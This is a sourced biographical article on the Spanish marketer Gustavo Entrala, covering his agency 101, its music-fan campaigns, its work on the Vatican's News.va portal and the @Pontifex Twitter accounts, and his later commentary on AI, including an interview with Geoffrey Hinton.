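# Gustavo Entrala: a professional biography, from the agency 101 to commentary on AI

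## From journalism to the agency 101, up to 2009

Gustavo Entrala is a Spanish consultant, speaker and technology commentator who trained as a journalist and in 2001 co-founded 101, a digital marketing agency in Madrid. Outside Spain, he is known mainly for his work with the Vatican. 101 helped it start using social media, and on 12 December 2012 Benedict XVI sent the first message from @Pontifex, the Pope's Twitter account. Entrala has since left the agency. He sits on the European advisory board of LLYC, a communications consultancy. According to LLYC's profile page, *Gustavo Entrala*, he advises companies in banking, technology and consumer goods, writes a column for Forbes and runs a YouTube channel with more than 350,000 subscribers.

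### Training and the Recoletos newspapers

Entrala earned his journalism degree at the University of Navarra, whose School of Communication lists him in the class of 1993 and as a member of its alumni committee. The university gives his full name as Gustavo Entrala Torres and his birth as Barcelona, 1970. The year is consistent with Bergamo (2013), an interview in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S. Paulo that gives his age as 43. His birthplace is less certain. Escuelas Católicas' *Caro Gustavo Entrala* (2017), a speaker note that a Spanish association of Catholic schools wrote for its congress, describes him as a native of Granada who settled in Madrid. The university's entry seems more careful because it gives both surnames and a year, but that is weak evidence for choosing between the two.

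Before 101 he worked on moving two Grupo Recoletos newspapers online, the business daily Expansión and the sports daily Marca. Accounts of how large his part was differ. Escuelas Católicas wrote that he began his career by showing such titles the way to digitisation, which could describe an adviser or a young journalist who saw early that newspapers would move online. IPADE, a Mexican business school, reported on a talk in which he drew on his experience "launching the digital properties of Grupo Recoletos". That is a bigger claim, since launching a newspaper's website normally means having a team or at least a mandate. Both organisations had invited him to speak, so their descriptions probably come from Entrala himself, and neither includes a job title or a date. Escuelas Católicas puts the newspapers before the agency, so he most likely did this work between his degree in 1993 and March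 2001. In later talks he used the press and the music business as cautionary examples.

### A music business

Entrala and Carlos García-Hoz set up the agency in March 2001 under the name 101 rpm. The letters stand for revolutions per minute, the measure of a record's speed, which suited a firm whose customers were in music.

Most of what we know about these years comes from an interview published by acens, a Spanish hosting company. It is undated but must have taken place in late 2007, because the agency was a few months short of its seventh birthday and its revenue for 2007 was still a forecast. García-Hoz and the creative director, Pedro Arechaga, speak for the firm, and Entrala does not appear. The following account of the agency's method is García-Hoz's, told in hindsight to a friendly interviewer.

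The firm started, he said, at the height of the mp3, a compressed format that made songs easy to share online. 101 offered to find the people who bought record companies' music. At the time, labels sold through shops and promoted through radio and the press, so they could sell many copies without knowing who the buyers were.

For each singer or group, 101 searched the web for fans, and for users whose tastes made them likely to become fans, and gathered them into a database. It wrote to them whenever there was news about the artist, and with the news it offered things that fans would prize but that cost the label almost nothing. García-Hoz gave the examples of a chance to hear a track before its release and a prize draw for a guitar pick belonging to the group's leading member. By the time the new record reached the shops, people were already waiting for it.

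Letting a few thousand people hear a track early adds almost no expense, because the label has already paid to record it. A guitar pick costs a few cents in a shop but is worth far more to a fan once a particular guitarist has used it. In return, the label got a group of people who wanted to hear from it and whom it could write to again for the next record. acens named the databases and the value that 101 gave to each artist's community of fans as the method's two foundations. That value kept the databases useful, because people do not stay long on a mailing list that only carries advertisements.

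acens added a striking claim about results: nearly all the records that 101 promoted had reached number one in sales in their first week. It offered this as plain fact, but it printed no titles, no number of records and no chart positions, and the only people it interviewed from the agency had every reason to agree. The claim is not absurd. A sales chart counts copies sold within a week, so a promoter who persuades fans to buy on the first day rather than over two months can lift a record's peak position without selling one more copy overall, and that is exactly what the method was built to do. The difficulty is in knowing how much of the credit belongs to 101. Escuelas Católicas lists Madonna and three Spanish-language stars, David Bisbal, Alejandro Sanz and Miguel Bosé, among the artists for whose fans the agency made websites. If those were typical clients, many of their records would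 have gone to number one, or close to it, whoever ran the mailing list. A fair test would set records that 101 promoted beside comparable ones that it did not, and acens made no such comparison.

It is also not entirely clear what the young firm mostly sold. According to Escuelas Católicas, it made fan websites. García-Hoz said the agency was created to find fans, but in the same interview he said it had mainly built corporate sites before its first consumer campaign. The simplest explanation is that 101 earned much of its early money by making websites for labels and artists, and that the databases and fan communities grew around those sites.

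### From record buyers to Nokia and J&B

According to acens, the founders soon saw that the method might also work for companies selling ordinary consumer goods. They needed such clients because the agency could not grow by working only for record companies. By late 2007, by acens's account, the band Radiohead was undermining the position of every intermediary in the music business.

Nokia, the Finnish maker of mobile phones, was one of the first to try. It already had a customer club, so there was no need to search for fans, but many of the members had presumably stopped paying attention. To bring them back, 101 sent them a series of emails offering exclusive events and concerts. The agency had used the same approach for records. It offered people with some existing attachment something they could not easily get elsewhere, and counted on their being better disposed when the company next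 had something to sell. But a concert costs much more than a guitar pick, so a campaign of this kind needs a client with a consumer brand's budget.

García-Hoz called the Nokia campaign a milestone. After it, the agency no longer depended entirely on music and moved from making websites to running online marketing campaigns. He gave no figures for how many members came back or what they bought, so the campaign is better evidence that the agency's business changed than that the method worked outside music.

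One of 101's projects from the summer of 2007 was the website for J&B's Electric Hotel. J&B, a Scotch whisky brand owned by Diageo, took over several Spanish hotels that summer for a series of large parties, as part of a campaign called Nightology. Visitors to the site could explore a three-dimensional hotel in any order and find hundreds of small surprises and references to the brand. This is known as experiential marketing, in which a company tries to associate itself with something people enjoy doing and says comparatively little about the product. acens wrote that the site made the Nightology experience real both for people who went to the parties and for those who stayed at home.

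J&B's website, a virtual hotel, was very different from the mailing list of the music years. It had no single release day to build towards, acens mentions no database of drinkers behind it, and a virtual hotel was not a cheap extra. The site did keep the earlier idea that a company should first give its audience something worth having, in this case the website itself. acens did not report visitor numbers or any effect on sales. Outside firms may have built part of the site, since García-Hoz mentioned in the same interview that the agency was outsourcing complex 3D projects, filming and animation.

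### The firm in 2007

By the end of 2007 the agency had 35 employees, with two more about to join, and expected revenue of 2.9 million euros for the year, or roughly 83,000 euros per employee. The revenue figure is the firm's own forecast and does not indicate profit, particularly because the agency subcontracted part of its production.

The founders dropped "rpm" because it tied the agency to music, which had shrunk to what acens called a residual part of the business. The client list supports this, at least by number. Of the fourteen main clients acens named, only Alejandro Sanz, Warner Music and EMI Music are recording artists or record companies. The others include the property company Metrovacesa, the directories business Yell Publicidad, the radio stations COPE and Cadena 100, the public relations firm Weber Shandwick and a stage musical about Anne Frank. Nokia is absent, but the list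 ends in an ellipsis and may be incomplete.

García-Hoz and Arechaga also described how the agency worked. Until shortly before the interview, programmers had communicated with everyone else through a single technical contact. The agency had now put them into teams organised by client, so that they could talk directly to the people they worked with, and it favoured staff who could move between fields, such as technology and creative work. Arechaga said that 101 turned down new accounts when taking them would hurt the service to existing ones, though agencies often say this about themselves. The complaint about deadlines is more convincing. García-Hoz and Arechaga said that time limited digital projects more than technology did, because clients had little sense of how much work video, games and virtual worlds now required, or of why specialists in them should cost more.

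Arechaga was wary of viral advertising, although acens credited the agency with well-known examples of it. He defined "viral" as success through unconventional channels, with messages that are not always commercial. He thought audiences had become less trusting and now asked what each clip was trying to sell them, so many brands had started borrowing hits that had spread on their own. He cited Pepsi, which had built a World Cup campaign around Chinese teenagers who became famous for their version of a Backstreet Boys song.

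The partners also had modest plans. 101 was already working for J&B in Amsterdam, and García-Hoz thought following global clients like this was the natural way to expand abroad, but he had no date in mind. He considered Spanish agencies very competitive in Europe on quality and cost, although Eastern European rivals were beginning to undercut them with somewhat lower-quality work. The agency was also developing a service to tell companies what people were writing about them online, how they compared with competitors and how they might answer criticism. García-Hoz said more and more brands wanted this information, and acens wrote that marketing directors were starting to prioritise knowing what people said about a brand, whether or not it related to a particular campaign.

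### Entrala's own part

García-Hoz co-founded the firm and explained its method, and in 2007 he spoke for its strategy while Arechaga spoke for the creative side. Entrala's day-to-day work is less clear. Escuelas Católicas credits him with launching the agency alongside García-Hoz out of a passion for music. IPADE calls him the agency's founder and former chief executive, and credits him personally with guiding the digital positioning of many brands, including Nokia, Diageo, Warner Music and EMI. Those four match the clients and campaigns in the acens interview, so there is no reason to doubt that the agency worked for them. But IPADE was introducing a guest, and chief executives often get personal credit for their whole firm's work. None of these sources gives him a specific role in the fan databases, the Nokia emails or the virtual hotel.

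His position is better documented by 2011, when the Spanish newspaper ABC described him as the agency's director general and García-Hoz as its creative director, the title Arechaga had held in 2007. Either the partners had changed roles since then or titles at 101 were fairly loose. Either way, the titles suggest that Entrala ran the company while García-Hoz oversaw the creative work, though it would be a guess to assume the same arrangement in the early years.

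The only description of the agency's approach in Entrala's own words also dates from after the Vatican work had begun. In *Benedicto XVI se zambulló en las redes sociales*, an article in the Catholic weekly Alfa y Omega, he said that the people at 101 had a lot of cheek and that the company's business was to find opportunities in the market. By then it also had a training school, with classes on communication strategy and crisis management. This is a broader and less technical idea of the job than the one García-Hoz had given acens. An agency that works this way looks for an organisation with a problem and writes to it without waiting for a brief, as Entrala did in the summer of 2009, when he posted a letter to the Vatican's spokesman.

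## 101's work for the Vatican, from News.va to @Pontifex

Entrala wrote because of a letter to the world's bishops that Benedict XVI had published a few months earlier, in March 2009, according to his interview with Crux (2017), an American Catholic news site. In other interviews he has paraphrased the letter loosely. He told Bergamo, for example, that the Pope thought more communication over the internet could have prevented some of the Church's crises.

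In *Letter of His Holiness Pope Benedict XVI to the Bishops*, Benedict XVI (2009) defended his decision to lift the excommunication of four bishops from the Society of Saint Pius X, a traditionalist group. One of them, Richard Williamson, whom Crux calls a Holocaust denier, had made remarks about the Holocaust in an interview on Swedish television. The interview aired on 21 January 2009, three days before the Vatican announced its decision, and soon spread widely on YouTube, according to the news report *Pope says he regrets ‘mistakes’ over ‘Holocaust’ case* (2009).

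Benedict admitted two mistakes. His officials could have spotted the problem early by looking online, and he promised that the Holy See would "pay greater attention to that source of news". The Vatican had also failed to explain what lifting an excommunication did and did not mean when it published the decision. He mentioned the internet only as something his officials should have read. Entrala combined the two mistakes and took the letter as a call for the Church to communicate better online. That reading suited an agency selling communication services, but it was not unreasonable, since the Vatican had trouble explaining itself.

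### From the letter to the seminar

According to Escuelas Católicas, 101 sent its letter by post because it could not find an official email address. Entrala told ABC that the letter was a shot in the air. He had half forgotten it when Federico Lombardi, the Vatican's spokesman, called and asked him to come to Rome in two weeks.

Accounts of the wait differ. ABC gives three months, Escuelas Católicas four, Alfa y Omega four and a half, and Crux five. The seminar took place in November, so Lombardi probably called in late October or early November. A three-month wait would mean the letter was posted around the start of August, which fits ABC's story that a friend showed Entrala the Pope's text on a brutally hot day in Madrid. A five-month wait would put it around the start of June. ABC's account is also the earliest, dating from less than two years after the call, so three months seems the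 best guess.

Entrala and García-Hoz taught the seminar at Vatican Radio. It lasted three days in every account except Crux's, in which Entrala remembers a week. Escuelas Católicas reports an audience of 25 people who worked in Vatican communications, and ABC adds that members of the Curia, the Vatican's central administration, took part.

The two partners argued that an institution that wants to matter has to be part of people's conversations, and that the Vatican needed to respond faster. Entrala told Alfa y Omega that they also described how large brands in trouble had recovered. One session dealt with the subjects the Church was talking about. In Crux, Entrala described a Church backed into a corner while people threw tennis balls at it. He argued that it could never take the initiative while it only answered questions on the most controversial issues, and advised it to start with the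 parts of its message that people found beautiful and discuss the consequences afterwards.

The participants then split into groups of about ten to come up with ideas. On the third day someone suggested putting all the Vatican's news sources in one place. The partners told ABC that this was not among the many proposals they had brought. They went home without a contract and heard nothing all winter. In May 2010 Archbishop Claudio Maria Celli called to say that he wanted to go ahead with the idea. Celli was president of the Pontifical Council for Social Communications, the Vatican department in charge of media policy.

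### News.va and the tweet of June 2011

Ten people at 101 worked on the site's design, programming and security from May 2010 to January 2011. Entrala flew to Rome once a month and held a video call with the Vatican every week. He told ABC that the agency had worked with enormous freedom, but he told Alfa y Omega that there had also been plenty of haggling. Before the launch, 150 bloggers from around the world visited the Holy See to look at the project, and he said their approval had mattered a great deal.

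News.va was an aggregator that took its main stories from Vatican Radio, the Vatican's television centre, the newspaper L'Osservatore Romano, the missionary news agency Fides, the Vatican Information Service and the Holy See's press office. An article from Opus Dei, the Catholic organisation, quotes Celli as saying that the portal had no editorial line and that each outlet would keep its independence. This probably made the project easier for the outlets to accept, because none had to give anything up. The older site, vatican.va, continued to host documents and basic information, as Monsignor Paul Tighe, Celli's deputy, explained in Fox News' *Pope Sends Out His First Tweet*.

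Dinmore (2011), reporting for the Financial Times, noted that the new site carried no advertising and had no search function, although it was meant to make things easier to find. Like ABC, he put the first day's traffic at about 250,000 visits. He also reported that the Catholic journalist Andrea Gagliarducci doubted that the site meant a new openness and saw an old generation trying to be young. Celli refused to let Dinmore see the newsroom, which gave some support to Gagliarducci's doubt. Celli also conceded that the Vatican was sometimes slow, but said he would be afraid of a Church with an instant answer to everything. 101 had told the Vatican to respond faster, advice it evidently accepted only in part.

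The site went live on 28 June 2011, the eve of the feast of Saints Peter and Paul. Benedict announced it on Twitter with a short message sent from an iPad. It was the first tweet by a pope, though it came not from his own account but from what Fox News described in December 2012 as a generic Vatican one. Reports disagree on whether he wrote the tweet himself. ABC reported that he typed it, while The Blaze's *Pope Uses an iPad, Tweets for the First Time* (2011) cites Vatican officials who said only that he touched the screen. The second version is more plausible because, by Entrala's account, Benedict had never seen an iPad before.

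101 had loaded the tablet with photographs from Benedict's life, including his ordination as a priest. Entrala told Alfa y Omega that the Pope asked him why the Church should be there at all. He answered that it was for the sake of young people, and the Pope was pleased.

### From a news account to @Pontifex

In mid-2011 Entrala told ABC that the Pope should have his own account and post four or five times a year. He said even so few posts would have great symbolic force, and he was sure that bishops and priests were already signing up after seeing the photograph of Benedict with the iPad. Some months later he told Alfa y Omega that the account would open in May, which must mean May 2012, and that the Pope would use it only on special occasions.

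Both forecasts were wrong. The account opened on 12 December 2012, seven months late, and by then the Vatican had already exceeded four or five messages a year. Fox News reported that someone had tweeted in Benedict's name every day during Lent. Vecchi (2012) reported in the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera that @Pontifex posted a greeting and three answers to questions from the public on its first day. Entrala had expected about that many messages in a year. His guess about the clergy was more accurate, if Tighe is right. Tighe told the newspaper Metro in March 2013 that many reluctant bishops had begun tweeting once Benedict did, but he gave no number.

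In early 2012, before @Pontifex, the Vatican opened an account called @Pope2YouVatican, which the American comedian Jon Stewart mocked, as Claire Diaz-Ortiz of Twitter recalled in CathNews' *Claire Diaz-Ortiz*. *Pontifex* is a traditional title of the popes and means "bridge builder" in Latin. According to Word&Way, the Vatican also wanted a handle that was fairly vague. Because the name belongs to the office, later popes could keep it, as Francis did in 2013 and Leo XIV did in 2025. Francis's Instagram account, @Franciscus, carried his own name instead. The Vatican archived it after his pontificate with more than 10 million followers, Catholic Review reported, and Leo had to start a new one.

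@Pontifex was a set of accounts, one for each language. ANSA's *Pope's Latin Twitter account reaches 500,000 followers* (2016) lists the original eight as Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, German, English and Arabic. The Vatican added a Latin account on 17 January 2013, and by May 2016 it had half a million followers.

Benedict sent the first message at the end of his weekly general audience, at about half past eleven. It began, "Dear friends, I am pleased to get in touch with you through Twitter." He was 85 and wrote his books in pencil. Vecchi described Celli bending over to show Benedict how to send the message, and Thaddeus Jones, an official of the Pontifical Council, then showing him how fast people were sharing it.

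The conversation that 101 had recommended was harder to arrange. According to Religion News Service, the Italian company Expert System analyzed 20,000 comments and questions addressed to the Pope. It found that most were irrelevant, ironic or sometimes offensive, though some users asked serious questions. Fox News reported that many people used the handle to raise the clerical sex abuse scandal. Vatican officials said they had expected hostility and accepted the risk. Staff screened the questions, and the three that Benedict answered on the first day were all about faith.

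### Who wrote the messages

Fox News reported that someone in the Secretariat of State, the Holy See's main governing office, would write Benedict's tweets, and that the Vatican insisted the words were the Pope's own because they came from his speeches, homilies and catechism lessons. Tighe told Metro that Benedict approved every message in Italian before the staff translated it. Translation took some care because a sentence that just fitted Twitter's 140-character limit in Italian could be too long in German.

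It is less clear how much Francis wrote. Entrala told Bergamo in October 2013 that Francis wrote about half of the content and that the team posted things he had said elsewhere for the rest. Four years later, in Crux, he said Celli had once told him that about half of the messages carried the Pope's "direct touch", which could mean anything from writing a tweet to changing a word. In Catholic News Agency's 2016 article *Pope Francis' Instagram success*, Monsignor Dario Edoardo Viganò, who ran the Vatican's new Secretariat for Communication, said instead that his staff drafted a batch of tweets from papal documents, homilies and the Gospels, and Francis marked each one he approved with an "F". Viganò was describing his own office's routine, so his account is the better one for 2016, but Francis may have written more in his first year.

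### The Pope App

101 was also working on mobile software. Entrala had told Alfa y Omega to expect an electronic book and applications that would alert people when the Pope was about to appear and let them watch live. *@Pontificex* (2013), an editorial in the Spanish Jesuit journal Razón y Fe, announced the app for mid-January 2013 and the book for the end of that year. The app would run on iPhones, Android phones and tablets and show pictures from cameras around the Vatican. By March, according to Metro, the free Pope App offered a calendar, images and webcam views. Entrala lists it among 101's creations, but neither the editorial nor Metro names the developer.

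### Followers

The eight accounts had more than a million followers when Benedict sent his greeting, including 645,000 on the English one. Vecchi put the total at nearly 1.5 million by that evening. The editorial in Razón y Fe put it at more than two million in January 2013.

Entrala told Bergamo that the pope's accounts had about three million followers at the end of Benedict's pontificate, but he told Crux about four million. An article from QUT, an Australian university, gives 1,587,037 followers for @pontifex on Benedict's last day. That must be the English account alone, since the combined total had already passed two million. If English speakers still made up about the same share as at the launch, the total was roughly two and a half million, which is closer to Entrala's lower figure.

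The accounts grew much faster under Francis. Entrala told Bergamo that they had about 10 million followers in October 2013, and told Crux that they had over 36 million in September 2017. ANSA (2017) reported more than 40 million that December, and L'Osservatore Romano's *Tenth anniversary of @Pontifex’s first tweet* (2022) gave more than 53 million in nine languages. LaPresse (2025) reported that the Vatican's communications department put the total at 52 million when Leo XIV took over the accounts in May 2025, so the audience had stopped growing. All these totals add up separate accounts, so anyone who follows the Pope in two languages is counted twice.

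Entrala told Crux that 101 had expected the Pope to match the Dalai Lama's Twitter following within a year. He put that following at six million in 2012, close to the 5,702,736 that White (2012) counted in *Spiritual wisdom in 140 characters or less* two days before the launch. He said @Pontifex overtook the Dalai Lama in June 2013, after six months. Entrala was recalling the forecast five years later, but if he remembered it correctly, 101 underestimated how fast the account would grow, as it had the number of messages.

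### Who deserves the credit

People who introduce Entrala tend to give him full credit for @Pontifex. An interview from the magazine Misión, which the Catholic website Almudí republished, opens by stating that he created the Pope's Twitter account. Entrala himself was more careful in Crux, where he said that 101 "helped with the creation and maintenance" of the account.

The agency's strongest claim is to News.va. Dinmore interviewed Celli and Jones and reported that 101 of Madrid had developed it. The idea came out of a discussion among Vatican staff that the partners ran, and the partners have never claimed to have brought it with them.

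Sources differ on whose idea the tweet of June 2011 was. Entrala told Alfa y Omega that 101 came up with having the Pope announce the portal on Twitter. The Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano credited Celli with the idea of promoting the Vatican's news there, but it quotes him only on how readily the Pope agreed. Both versions could be true if the agency suggested it to Celli and he took it to Benedict, which would have been the normal route for a contractor's proposal.

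101 was one of several parties involved in creating @Pontifex. In Escuelas Católicas, Entrala says that the agency spent 2011 and 2012 trying to convince the Vatican, which finally agreed in a call that began "Caro Gustavo". PBS's *Claire Diaz-Ortiz* (2013) says that Diaz-Ortiz worked with the Vatican to create the account. Religion News Service says that Twitter "engineered" the launch as part of a wider effort to sign up famous people. Metro says that Tighe's staff created the account. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) adds that interns from Villanova University helped start the Pope's presence on Twitter and tracked down impostors.

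Vecchi's description of the launch, the fullest available, doesn't mention 101 either. It describes a team of about ten drawn from the Secretariat of State and the Pontifical Council, and names Celli, Jones, the communications adviser Greg Burke, two Villanova interns and Diaz-Ortiz, who worked mainly on protecting the account from hackers. The Panamanian newspaper Día a Día listed the five men the Vatican chose to present the account to the press on 3 December, and all of them came from the Vatican. Outside agencies often stay out of sight on such occasions, so 101's absence from the presentation means little, but its absence from Vecchi's description of the preparations is harder to explain if 101 was leading them.

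The best support for Entrala's version of events outside his own interviews is the editorial in Razón y Fe. According to the editorial, work on a personal account began in February 2012 and involved the Pope, the Pontifical Council, managers from Twitter, communications experts and the two partners of 101. The editorial appeared only a month after the account's launch, but it is careless. It misspells the account's name and Entrala's surname, and it puts the launch of News.va in 2012. Some details also sound as if they came from the agency, such as the claim that the Pope's iPad was "made in Madrid", presumably a garbled reference to the photographs.

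Diaz-Ortiz's recollection in CathNews suggests how these accounts fit together. She said that when she approached the Vatican in early 2012, she found people who had already been pushing for an individual account. Entrala had called for one in print in mid-2011, so he was certainly among the early advocates. It is unclear whether he changed anyone's mind, since Celli and Tighe showed little reluctance and only Entrala says that 101 persuaded the Vatican. It seems most likely that 101 argued for the account early and advised on it, and that Vatican officials and Twitter did most of the work of launching it.

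### The Church as a brand

Entrala told Alfa y Omega that he took on the work for a religious reason, to use what he knew to help spread his deepest convictions. But he approached the job as a marketer, telling Bergamo that he saw the Catholic Church as a brand and that a brand has to move people. The strategy relied on people's affection for the Pope, which he believed had survived the abuse crisis and disagreement over the Church's view of homosexuality. He also had an older complaint about the Church's appearance. According to Escuelas Católicas, the posters he saw in churches made him wonder when the Church had divorced aesthetics.

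Celli was less comfortable with this language. He joked to Dinmore that he should say "tablet" instead of "iPad" because the Vatican did not advertise brands, and he defended its slowness by saying that it was not selling commercial products. The editorial in Razón y Fe supported the account but expressed concern that the Pope's words would become one more message among the dozens or hundreds that users receive each day. A brand manager would usually respond by making the message more appealing, but that does not really meet the objection if the message is supposed to be more than appealing.

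The follower numbers support Entrala's point about affection. In the eight months after Benedict stepped down, the account grew from perhaps two and a half million followers to 10 million. It kept the same name and advisers but had a new Pope, so little of the growth can be 101's doing.

By 2017 Entrala was calling Francis the most authentic of the world's leaders. He told Crux that Francis had a message anyone could understand and lived by it, as when he washed the feet of prisoners, including Muslims. The Vatican had been Entrala's client until the contract ended in December 2016, and he had gone to Rome about every three months to advise on what young adults were watching and reading and how to reach them. When Francis joined Instagram in 2016, the Vatican's own team handled the launch, and 101 was not directly involved.

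## Speaking, advising and the YouTube channel on AI

Entrala probably stepped down as head of 101 before its Vatican contract ended in December 2016, though the date he left is unknown. Proa Comunicación's *From manuscript to Twitter*, an undated note about a talk he gave on the papal account, calls him the agency's founder and chief executive, so he ran 101 for at least a while after @Pontifex opened in December 2012. When he spoke at the business school IPADE on "Tuesday, May 31st", the school introduced him as 101's former chief executive.

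IPADE's report dates the talk to Tuesday 31 May but doesn't give the year. Since the launch of @Pontifex, 31 May has fallen on a Tuesday only in 2016 and 2022, and 2016 looks more likely. The talk was about digital transformation, the changes a company makes to its products and ways of working when its business moves online. A ninety-minute talk on that subject in May 2022 would probably have covered the pandemic, which the report doesn't mention. The report doesn't mention a YouTube channel either, but it is short and could have left out both.

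If the talk took place in 2016, Entrala gave up the top job while 101 was still working for the Vatican, and he continued to advise the Vatican for some months. That fits the speaker note from September 2017, in which Escuelas Católicas described 101 as a firm he had launched, gave him no title there, and listed a blog and a podcast as his current projects. It is unclear why he left or whether he kept a stake in the firm.

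### Stories that do not end well

Entrala told his IPADE audience of students, alumni and faculty that business schools usually hear from people who succeeded, whereas most stories of digital transformation end badly. He gave print media and music as examples of failure, and cosmetics and banking as examples of success. He knew print media and music first-hand from Recoletos and the early years of 101.

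Entrala argued that nobody can see the future, but a company can form a hypothesis about it and test it by choosing concrete actions, setting goals for them and monitoring the results. His own poor guess about how often the Pope would tweet shows why this is useful.

The four industries are weaker evidence for this advice than they seem. Anyone can copy and share a song or news story for free, but cosmetics are physical products, and new banks need time and money to get a licence. Cosmetics firms and banks may have coped better because the internet threatened them less, regardless of any experiments their managers ran. A newspaper that had outlived its rivals by experimenting during the same crisis would be stronger evidence, but IPADE doesn't report one.

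Entrala also told leaders to listen to young people, because "that's where the ideas are coming from", and not to dismiss something just because they didn't understand it. He closed by saying that humanity had done essentially the same thing for 195,000 years, had only started to evolve in the past 5,000, and had to stop being afraid of change. This rousing ending fits poorly with his case studies, because a newspaper publisher or record company in the years he was describing had good reason to be afraid.

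### The blog, the podcast and the Catholic schools

At the Catholic schools' congress in 2017, Entrala gave a talk called "De Summus Pontifex a @pontifex" ("From Supreme Pontiff to @pontifex") about the Vatican work that had made his name. According to Escuelas Católicas, he discussed communication as a bridge within the Church and a means of evangelising, and how the @pontifex account had changed between Benedict and Francis.

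His other projects at the time had little to do with the Church. He wrote Inspirinas, a blog about communication and trends, and followed his own advice about listening to young people by making Cassetify, a music podcast, with his niece, Natalia. The show's blurb in the podcast directory entry Rephonic's *CASSETify* describes her as a millennial who has never bought a record. He belongs to the generation of Naranjito, the orange that was the mascot of the 1982 World Cup in Spain, and used to rewind his cassettes with a Bic pen. The blurb calls them both "coolhunters", people who look for trends before they become popular. Each month they picked five hit songs and discussed what the songs showed about changes in culture.

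Rephonic lists ten episodes, fewer than expected for a monthly show that was running by September 2017 and still going in January 2019. Either the pair skipped months or the directory is incomplete. In the latest episode listed, they review the music of 2018 and promise details of a new season. One listener enjoyed the "acento granaino" (Granada accent), which is slight evidence that Entrala was born in Granada rather than Barcelona, although the listener could have meant Natalia, and people don't always grow up where they were born.

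The podcast's audience seems to have been small but fond of it. It has 17 ratings, averaging 4.8 out of 5.

### Advising companies

Entrala now makes at least part of his living by advising companies on what is coming next. LLYC describes this as work on "future strategies" for brands and institutions, and says he also gives workshops on digital culture and emerging technologies. It lists the Vatican and the Spanish government among the bodies he has advised, but doesn't say which Spanish ministry hired him, when or for what.

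Entrala sits on LLYC's advisory board, which has about 20 members, according to LLYC (2025). Antonio Fournier chairs it. In an undated announcement of five earlier appointments, LLYC said the board helps its management spot trends and changes that could affect clients' results. Two of those five were former government ministers, and the two people who joined in October 2025 came from banking supervision and economics. Entrala is presumably there for his knowledge of technology and popular culture.

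Entrala advises technology companies, so he comments on an industry in which he has clients. The banks and consumer brands he works with are also among the main buyers of technology. LLYC names none of his current clients, so his viewers and Forbes readers can't tell from its profile whether a company he discusses is paying him. There is no evidence that a client has influenced anything he has published. His IPADE talk is mildly reassuring, because he used print media as an example of failure even though the school listed the newspaper publisher Vocento among his clients. But one of his two success stories was banking, and the list also included the bank Bankinter.

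His work also gives him a more general commercial interest in the subject. A consultant on the future has more to sell when people expect it to be very different from the present, even if he has no clients in technology.

### The YouTube channel and the Hinton interview

Going by LLYC's undated subscriber count, the YouTube channel is far larger than anything else Entrala is known to have made under his own name. It is unclear when he started it. Escuelas Católicas didn't mention a channel when it listed his projects in September 2017, so it was probably small or didn't exist yet. It is also unclear when AI became a main subject, but by the end of 2025 he was interviewing one of the best-known people in the field.

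Entrala interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate whose work helped lay the foundations of today's AI. The Colombian writer Carlos José Guarnizo discusses the interview in Sur's *La inteligencia que inquieta*, together with one that Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, gave to Jon Hernández on 8 May 2026. Guarnizo says Entrala's interview took place five months earlier, or about December 2025. Hinton also appeared on CNN on 28 December, and Zhao (2025) published a long conversation with him two days later.

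Guarnizo's essay is a poor substitute for a transcript. He quotes only three words of Hinton's and none of Entrala's questions, and he doesn't always distinguish paraphrase from his own reflections. He also says he wrote the essay with help from AI, and offers this as an example of machines taking over intellectual work.

The clearest point he attributes to Hinton is that AI systems could overtake people in many kinds of thinking, and that there would then be no guarantee that people could fully control them. As Guarnizo explains it, the worry doesn't depend on Hollywood-style evil machines. A modern AI system learns patterns from data rather than following only rules written by programmers. It can arrive at solutions its designers never planned, so they can't fully predict what it will do. That matters more if the system is also better at strategy than they are.

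Hinton discussed control differently in his conversation with Zhao, who came away with the idea of a future with AI "built not on dominance, but on care". Guarnizo's account includes nothing like this. Hinton may not have raised it with Entrala, or Guarnizo may have left it out because it didn't suit the dark tone of his essay.

Guarnizo says that Hinton gave a warning about work but reports hardly any of it. The list of threatened professions (lawyers, programmers, analysts and designers) appears to be Guarnizo's own, as does the argument that people who lose such work also lose part of their identity. A warning about jobs would be consistent with what Hinton was saying elsewhere that month. In a Fortune article, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get* (Ma, 2025), he predicts that AI will improve again in 2026 and be able to "replace many other jobs".

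Guarnizo does quote three words, "aprenda a pensar", or "learn to think". They sound like an answer to a question about what young people should study, but that is a guess. Guarnizo takes them as a criticism of schools that train people to memorise, calculate and follow procedures, the skills AI is replacing first. He then suggests that Hinton meant critical thinking, ethical judgement, deep creativity and an understanding of context, but he calls this Hinton's "implicit" answer, so the list is his own interpretation. As career advice, "learn to think" is hard to reconcile with Hinton's first point. If machines are going to overtake people in many kinds of thinking, being good at it may not protect anyone's job for long. The phrase makes more sense as advice about how to live, or how to judge a machine's answers.

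Guarnizo called the two conversations a historical symptom, the testimony of a civilisation that suspects it has made something it doesn't fully understand. But he was interested in Hinton and Bengio, and gave no opinion of Entrala as an interviewer. One essay also can't show how the interview was received more widely.

Entrala's views on AI are much harder to establish than Hinton's. Neither LLYC nor Guarnizo reports what Entrala thinks about the technology's dangers, its effect on jobs or the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Nor do they give any dated forecast of his to check against events up to December 2026. The nearest thing is his advice at IPADE to stop being afraid of change, but he was talking about companies moving online, and both possible years for the advice are before ChatGPT came out in November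 2022.
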